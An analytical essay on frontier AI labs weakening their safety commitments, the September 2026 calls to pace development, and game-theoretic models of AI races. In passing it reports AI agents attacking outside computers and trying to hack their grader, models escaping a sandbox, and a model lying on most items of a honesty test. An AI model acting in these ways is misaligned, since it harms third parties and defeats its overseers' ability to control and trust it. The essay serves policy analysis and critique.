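Anthropic's policy had been the strictest of the three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

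The rewrite of February 24, 2026 split this promise into what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, it recommends that every developer be able to show that even malicious employees could not use the model to help cause a catastrophe. At that level, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all important development work, check the models' behaviour and publish the results. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not.

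In return, Anthropic promised more information. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers some models that it uses only internally. It also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals, which are not hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them.

The rewrite came out on the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025.

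### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept the White House commitments by splitting the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the original text. They looked for evidence that each of the sixteen companies had met them, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%.

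Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run without safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may protect its weights well and sensibly keep the details private, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. Some signatories also build few models of their own, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

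Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. This fits the idea that late adopters join a norm for appearances, but the first group also included most of the large developers, which have more safety staff and more to report. The study can't show whether the promises changed anyone's conduct, because it has no scores from before July 2023. It also stops at the end of 2024, before most of the framework revisions.

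The broadest assessment of the period after that is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, based mostly on public documents. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts", as Axios reports. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. Several reviewers share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk, so the grades reflect a demanding standard. Mistral, which failed, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers run and adapt models themselves.

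The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the texts. Anthropic's change is clear. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said only that its response to a dangerous model "may" include putting development "on hold", and by September it had removed those words from its description of response plans. OpenAI's change is less clear, because its 2025 framework still requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, though its clause about rivals allows the company to lower them.

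Companies have also stretched rules they left in place. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule covered only models that can also act alone for long periods. The framework partly supports this reading, because it lists the rule as a "potential response" to that ability. But the rule's wording refers to a High rating in *any* tracked category and sets no second condition.

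xAI had less of an excuse. It promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said that the limit did not apply to a coding tool.

Neither company needed a rival clause. A company that interprets its own rules can usually get out of a commitment more quietly than by announcing that a competitor forced it to.

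### The companies' reasons and the critics' answers

Karnofsky mainly argues that the early promises set the wrong requirements. He thinks the old policy made Anthropic much better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with weapons, because that goal was hard but achievable. The goals for more powerful models were not achievable, because they seemed to require protection against theft by the most capable governments, which the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such models within two years, and the policy would then have required a pause that might last for years.

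According to Karnofsky, this produced "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Gallagher quotes the same admission as evidence that companies should not assess themselves at all, and wants independent bodies to write the standards and check compliance. Both may be right. A company that faces no penalty for reporting danger will find it easier to be honest, which fits Kuran's account of why people hide their views. But reporting danger was supposed to have consequences, and the largest of these was the pause, which has been removed.

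The second reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made no sense for the company to bind itself while rivals were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky goes further and denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain if they could trust each other. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity, which means that their threshold for slowing down would not be met however many others did so.

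Gallagher largely accepts this diagnosis, and writes that Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost. These critics see competition as a reason for binding rules on every company, and think a promise that lasts only until competition makes it expensive was never worth much. Anthropic's argument is also weak because any company can say that it must stay ahead of less careful rivals. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before finding out the consequences of keeping it.

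Karnofsky also defends the revision as honest. He doubts that any frontier company would stop for long on its own because of such a policy, so he prefers to admit this early rather than abandon the promise at the last moment. The change took about a year of work, which counts against the charge that Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes.

But some people had taken the promise literally. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment to which outsiders should hold the company. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, who had seemed consistent. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The revision may be candid about Anthropic's position in 2026 while also showing that in 2023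 the company let people think its policy was more binding than it was. It will also make the next such promise from any company harder to believe.

### Cascade, drift or common pressure

If the loosening were a cascade, we would expect each company to move soon after a rival and to find it easier than the rival did. The main revisions since late 2024 came in this order:

| Date | Company | Looser | Stricter |
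|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adoption "may depend" on other companies | First measures against models that deceive their developers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Rival clause; persuasion no longer a tracked risk | Self-improvement becomes a tracked risk in its own right |
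| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | ASL-3 safeguards switched on |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | "On hold" removed from response plans; rivals' weak safeguards count in favour of release | Harmful manipulation becomes a tracked risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | No promise to pause alone | Regular risk reports |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | – | Earlier warning levels; stronger security |
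| July 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer employees must see the full risk reports | Anthropic must disclose when it has cut something from the public version |

Some of the loosening was gradual. According to Anthropic's own history of the policy, the company lengthened its testing interval after finishing one round of tests three days late, and said the extra time would improve the tests' quality. This change did not depend on any rival's actions. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI made its compulsory testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI explained that the risk from persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

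The larger changes look more like separate responses to the same competition than like companies copying each other. Anthropic's rewrite came ten months after OpenAI's clause about rivals, whereas executives have followed each other's statements within hours or days. Karnofsky began arguing for the rewrite in February 2025, two months before OpenAI published its clause. Both companies' terms about rivals trace back to METR's 2023 proposal, so their resemblance is poor evidence that one copied the other. Google DeepMind's next revision after Anthropic's rewrite was mostly stricter, though it came only seven weeks later and Google had probably drafted much of it already.

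Permission from peers may still have helped. By February 2026 both of Anthropic's main rivals had tied their safeguards to what others did, which must have made it easier to argue inside Anthropic that holding out alone was pointless. Only internal documents could show how much this mattered. However, the permission effect predicts a lighter penalty for later movers, and critics were not noticeably gentler with Anthropic for coming last.

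## The calls for a slower pace in September 2026

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone in February 2026. On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay urging every leading AI company to slow down, and the leaders of SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. This episode resembles a norm cascade more than any other in the AI industry. It is also easier to check than most because each statement is timestamped and the companies then had to decide whether to delay real models.

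### Earlier warnings

People had left AI companies over safety before. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

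Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither post led the head of a rival lab to call for a slower pace. Three of the four lab leaders signed the statement on extinction risk in the month Hinton left, but it didn't include a call to slow down.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off testing environment. The letter asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, so even someone who wanted another year at full speed could sign it.

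The signatories, who included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, mattered more than the request itself. From July onwards, neither Amodei nor Sam Altman had much reason to think that talk of pacing would shock senior people at either company.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay appeared. His post accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" passed 100 million views within days, at least sixteen times as many as Leike's, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical. (The counts cover different periods, and a view can mean that someone scrolled past.)

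Several people who still worked at Anthropic then publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". They risked more than Coxon did, since he had already given up his job. A threshold model predicts roughly this pattern once somebody has gone first, although Anthropic probably tolerates such statements better than most employers, so these employees' thresholds may already have been low.

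Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

Lichtenberg's main explanation for why this warning spread when the others had not is that people were already angry about data centers. Three separate opinion trackers found that the public turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said it was not good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Sharma had resigned just as opinion was turning, and Hinton and Leike had resigned well before. But people can resent their electricity bills without fearing extinction, so this explains why the audience was hostile better than it explains why the fear of extinction took hold.

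Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, in which people found the warning plausible partly because they kept hearing it. An early burst of attention, perhaps from an algorithm or a few popular accounts, may have given Coxon's post a start that Sharma's never had. Under either explanation, the size of the audience is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

### September 12, hour by hour

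In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, and admitted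 that Anthropic had experienced similar but milder incidents.

He also said he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models, and he thought an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk.

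His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

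Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow anything down by itself. The slowing happens in the second and third steps, which depend on other people.

Most of the positions in the last column come from Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) and Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Berkowitz also timed the replies.

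| Eastern time | Leader | Statement | Position already on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei | Calls for slower growth in capabilities | Anthropic backed having the option to pause, if others did too |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk | "Dario is right" | Signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause; suggested in summer 2026 that lab leaders meet and test each other's models |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman | Agrees "that we need to pace the frontier" and accepts outside evaluators | In August OpenAI had said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns |
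| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis | Says that "the direction is correct" but the details need work | Had said he would support a pause; proposed an industry-funded body to set standards and test models |

Musk's reply surprised people the most. Berkowitz writes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. That seems to conflict with his signature on the 2023 letter, though he signed it before his own AI company had released anything. Anthropic also rents a great deal of data center capacity from Musk, so he was endorsing a customer and risked less than it appears. A slower Anthropic might eventually need less capacity, but one friendly sentence was unlikely to lose him the contract.

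Altman later said that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases have significant costs. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) By that definition, a company could pace itself without limiting capabilities, just by running checks that take time. None of the four leaders said how much slower he wanted to go.

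### The executives who disagreed

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in reply on Tuesday, September 15, that people won't want agents that ignore their instructions, so every lab already has a strong incentive to make its models behave (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). That incentive works less well for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers, who can go elsewhere. Hugging Face's computers, for example, came under attack regardless of whether OpenAI's customers were satisfied.

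Zuckerberg's better answer for that case was that AI companies face "significant liability" for the damage they cause. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes Amodei describes.

Zuckerberg's most persuasive point was that Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety and security. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we ..." he said, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Holding back a finished product for months is probably a bigger sacrifice for a company than endorsing an essay. But Amodei wanted a different kind of restraint, because Meta could keep building stronger models while Muse was delayed. Zuckerberg also wanted companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement, so the two were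 closer on the danger that worried Amodei most than they appeared in the headlines.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke the same day at a conference where Amodei also appeared. He said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He wanted no new laws. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales to several of them at once. Amodei told the audience that companies should examine their own record before attacking a rival's, and that businesses were using only 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving.

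Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the plan's idea of resident evaluators, but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the effort and that other countries and academic researchers needed a say. Karpf (2026) makes a sharper version of this objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreeing that a commercial race is likely to produce the worst outcomes but pointing out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed to slow it down.

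That Saturday night, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down at once, without waiting for the government, if they believed what they were saying. If they did not, he wrote, their call for a slower pace was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

These replies are evidence against a completed norm cascade. In Sunstein's account, holdouts attract disapproval after the tipping point. Three days after four rivals had agreed in public, the heads of Meta and Nvidia chose to contradict them, so whatever disapproval the two expected did not deter them. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) shows Zuckerberg still contradicting the rivals in late September.

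On September 29 both camps nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its six corporate signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it is voluntary.

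Basu sums up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", which Huang could accept as easily as Altman. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. Within seventeen days of the essay, the leading companies had agreed in writing to outside evaluation, the easiest part of Amodei's plan, but not to any measure that would slow them down.

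### Hidden worry, common shock or lobbying

The others' statements after Amodei's essay did not go far beyond what they had said before. We would expect a larger change if the essay had freed them to voice worries they had been hiding. Altman had perhaps the most to reveal, because in 2025 he had called it "disastrous" to require government approval of models. But as Huamani reports, OpenAI's Chris Lehane had written days before the essay that the company favoured an international approach to deciding when to slow or halt AI development, and that it accepted its models might improve more slowly as a result.

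Proving that executives had hidden their worry would also require private records from before September, and the only one that reporters have described suggests the opposite. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the silent worry at OpenAI was mostly among its staff, and executives discounted it rather than secretly sharing it. Kuran's model fits the employees better than their bosses, since nearly a quarter of those who signed the July letter withheld their names, and Coxon's colleagues spoke up only after he had.

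The leaders may have been responding to a common shock, which would have moved them at about the same time even if none of them had heard the others. There is good evidence for this explanation. OpenAI slowed Astra a month before the essay. On Friday, September 11, a day before Amodei published anything, Altman gave the interview in which he ruled out a stock-market listing that year. Amodei names the Hugging Face incident as a cause, and all four leaders could see the polls, the outcry over Coxon and the coming elections.

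But a shock alone doesn't explain why three leaders answered Amodei by name, or why Altman took up the proposal for outside evaluators within two and a half hours. Nor does it explain why Meta and Nvidia went through the same summer and came to the opposite conclusion. The shock may have affected companies differently, since the escaped models were OpenAI's and Nvidia trains few frontier models of its own, but a similar explanation could be found afterwards for any company that didn't change its position.

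The third explanation is that the leaders wanted to influence the rules. If so, they would address lawmakers and give up nothing until a law forced everyone to. The first prediction is true. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a national testing law and a block on selling the most advanced chips to China on the same day the essay appeared. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and working with evaluators seems much easier for the companies to accept than that.

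Amodei's later proposals fit this explanation less well. In November he wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that following it should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted protection from regulators would normally ask for the opposite, although strict rules can still suit a large company, which can afford the lawyers. Lobbying is also not evidence that a leader is insincere, because he may be frightened and still want rules that favour his company.

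I would read the dates differently if Altman had said nothing before noon on Saturday. Because he had already spoken, the most likely explanation is that the summer's incidents and the public anger brought all four leaders close to speaking, and Amodei's essay gave them a day, a phrase and a plan to agree on. Of the four effects a statement can have, this is mainly coordination, with some permission for Musk and Hassabis, who could endorse a rival's detailed plan without defending one of their own. OpenAI would probably have called for a slower pace that autumn without the essay, but the four labs would probably not have done so on the same day.

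### What the companies did next

The companies acted fastest on their statements about independent evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November, keeping a promise Altman had made on September 12. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

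In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation and lists steps Anthropic had already taken. The main one was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it needed to.

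Anthropic also paused some model launches. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference is awkward for him, since a company that believes 60 days is right could wait that long voluntarily. Competition easily explains the difference, because only a law would make rivals wait too.

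A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Outsiders do not know how many researchers are involved or how long they will stay, so they cannot tell how much capabilities work Anthropic is giving up.

Another commenter there wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and would then have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. A third replied that an insider would expose such a public lie. Amodei's essay can't settle the question, but the evaluators might, if their access covers training schedules and they are free to publish their findings. Checking this would be a good early test of whether they are useful. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks,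 who had asked for voluntary slowing as proof of good faith, was not persuaded and also called the November plan "regulatory capture".

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's price is weak evidence of how investors reacted, particularly for a new stock, but an executive who stays quiet for fear of shareholders would have some reason to reconsider.

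It is harder to tell how much OpenAI gave up. Slowing Astra was a real sacrifice, but it came a month before the calls for a slower pace, so they can't have caused it. Altman also put off the company's stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which suggests that it could still raise the money without a listing. On the day of the White House accord, it launched a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. The commenter who mentioned Anthropic's researchers thinks that OpenAI lost about six weeks to safety problems that autumn. If so, its delay was about as long as Anthropic's, but OpenAI was reacting to problems and Anthropic says it was not.

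Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI both supported Amodei in September, and Google and xAI signed the accord. Neither company appears in Lotz's account of the steps that followed the essays. Either could have delayed a model without announcing it, but an unannounced delay would not persuade a rival to slow down.

### How Anthropic expects others to follow

Amodei's second essay describes a way to spread a norm without chief executives having to agree. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He calls this part of a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

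Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but sees how it could mislead. Candidates for jobs at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they have a reason to say that a safety practice attracted them, even if the salary was the real attraction. The rival then overestimates how much engineers care about safety. This preference falsification favours caution, and Mowshowitz thinks its effects are usually good. However, a norm that spread this way would be fragile, because a company that later surveyed its recruits anonymously might find that few had cared.

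### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) takes this figure from the group's model of how quickly AI will improve as it takes over more AI research, but thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

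The number is so small because Anthropic did not stop its research. While training of the new model is on hold, staff keep improving their methods with the models they have, so the training will draw on six more weeks of work when it starts. As a rough illustration with an invented figure, suppose the new model would make research 7% faster than the current one does. Going without it for 42 days would then lose about 7% of 42 days' work, or three days.

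A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
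| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can fully automate AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The two rows that give exact numbers of days for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the rest come from Lifland. Both sources used the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Gould and Bostock explain that even a long wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

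By these estimates, Amodei's proposals would fall well short of the extra year or two he wanted. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Lifland thinks that even two years would be too few. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. That view made him likely to find six weeks inadequate, though he volunteered that his model understates the delay.

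The estimates also leave out Anthropic's stated purpose for the six weeks. If Anthropic uses them to make its model weights much harder to steal, that benefit doesn't depend on how long the pause delays dangerous capabilities. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks to its rivals while a company that did not wait builds dangerous AI almost as soon as it would have arrived otherwise.

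## Can safety norms form as fast as they collapse?

Four lab leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but another eleven weeks passed before Anthropic announced its training delay. A norm therefore appears to form much faster when we measure it by executives' statements than by their companies' actions.

Collapses also vary in speed. Some are sudden, because one company openly breaks the norm and its rivals follow at once. Others take years, because each company does slightly less than before and nobody objects. Incentives explain sudden collapses well, but a slow one can happen even in a company where nobody has decided to be less careful.

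### Five companies and one norm

Suppose five AI companies each choose between being careful and racing, without knowing what the others will choose. The points in the table stand for everything a company values, including profit and survival.

| A company's choice | All four rivals are careful | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a company believes that all four rivals will be careful with probability q. Being careful is then worth 3q points on average, and racing is worth 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q. Being careful is the better choice if 3q is greater than 1 + q, so q must exceed one half.

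The 50% threshold applies to the chance that all four rivals are careful. If they decide independently and each is careful with probability p, the company needs p⁴ to exceed 0.5, so each rival must be about 84% likely to be careful, compared with 50% if there were only one rival. Even a company that thinks each rival is 80% likely to be careful sees only a 41% chance that all four will be. It expects 1.23 points from care and 1.41 from racing, so it races.

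Breaking the norm is much easier than starting it. If all five companies are careful and one starts racing, perhaps under a new chief executive, each of the others gets 0 for care and 1 for racing, so they all switch. But if all five are racing and one becomes careful, it loses a point and the others have no reason to follow, so starting the norm takes all five.

This asymmetry is weaker if the companies don't decide independently. If they are all responding to the same law or alarming incident, and each expects its rivals to all make the same choice, a company needs only 50% confidence that the group will comply, rather than 84% confidence that each member will. An event that everybody sees can therefore start a norm about as quickly as a breach can end it.

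### When racing alone pays more

Suppose a company that races while all its rivals are careful gets 4 points instead of 2, and the other numbers stay the same. Racing is then worth 4q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + 3q. Care is still worth 3q, so racing is worth one point more whatever q is. Even a company that is certain its rivals are sincere will race, because it prefers 4 points to 3. All five companies reason this way and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

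Statements of intent influence companies by raising q, so they have no effect here. A penalty could work, whether it is a fine or the loss of engineers who resign in disgust. If it lowers a company's payoff from racing by more than one point, care has the higher payoff at every value of q.

Which of the two cases applies depends on how much the last company still racing would gain. The gain is large if customers stay with whoever gets ahead and rivals can't catch up, but small if rivals notice within weeks and start racing too, or if an accident at the reckless company would ruin that company as well. The gain may also differ between companies. A laggard could see racing during a pause as its only chance of winning, even if the leader would be happy to keep the pause, which is roughly what Karnofsky fears.

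### What formal models of AI races assume

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far competing teams would cut safety to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses

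s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. The enmity e runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five choose 20%, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity (e) eliminates the risk with two teams and cuts it to 60% with five. In this model, better relations between companies can reduce risk as much as having fewer companies.

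Openness can be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a competitor close behind cuts safety to stay in front. They also describe a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others. But they calculate only where this process ends, so their model can't show how long the decline takes or whether a recovery would take longer.

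*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about openness, finding that restraint is easier to sustain when firms can't hide their progress. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build up a lead before its rival responds.

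The two models' results differ because teams in the earlier one choose only once, so seeing a close rival can only tempt them to cut safety. In the later model, firms keep watching each other and can also retaliate. AI companies are more like these firms, provided they can find out what their rivals are building internally.

The firms' behaviour also depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh compare the risk from racing with two cutoffs:

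| Risk from racing | Stable pattern |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, between the two cutoffs, so the firms could settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects of the other.

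In that example, two firms that are level would each earn 0.40 times their starting profit by pacing together and 0.34 times by racing. But a leader that slows down to let a rival catch up earns slightly less than it would by racing on, if the rival is determined to race. Statements could matter a great deal to firms in this position, because both would be better off if both paced, and neither can make that happen alone.

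In one arrangement that sustains pacing, both firms go slowly, but if either departs from the plan they race forever, so a single breach ends the norm. Fudenberg and Koh also describe an arrangement in which the norm survives a lapse, because the leader pauses until the other firm catches up and then both pace again.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In Gan's scenarios, three labs compete through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the labs race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

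If one lab alone slows to the level that rule sets, its rivals cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is only about a quarter of what the rule achieves when all labs follow it. A voluntary pledge to follow the rule would fail because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan expects the White House accord to fail in the same way because it sets no limit on speed.

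In Gan's model, each lab sets one share of its computing power for research for the whole takeoff, so it can't punish a rival that cheats. The threat of such punishment sustains pacing between the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan also assumes that labs race hard, by setting the advantage of arriving first at whatever level makes them spend half their computing power on research. The starting risk of 75% is a judgement borrowed from the AI Futures Project. If it is 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model is good evidence that one lab's restraint achieves little if rivals ignore it, but weak evidence about whether they would ignore it.

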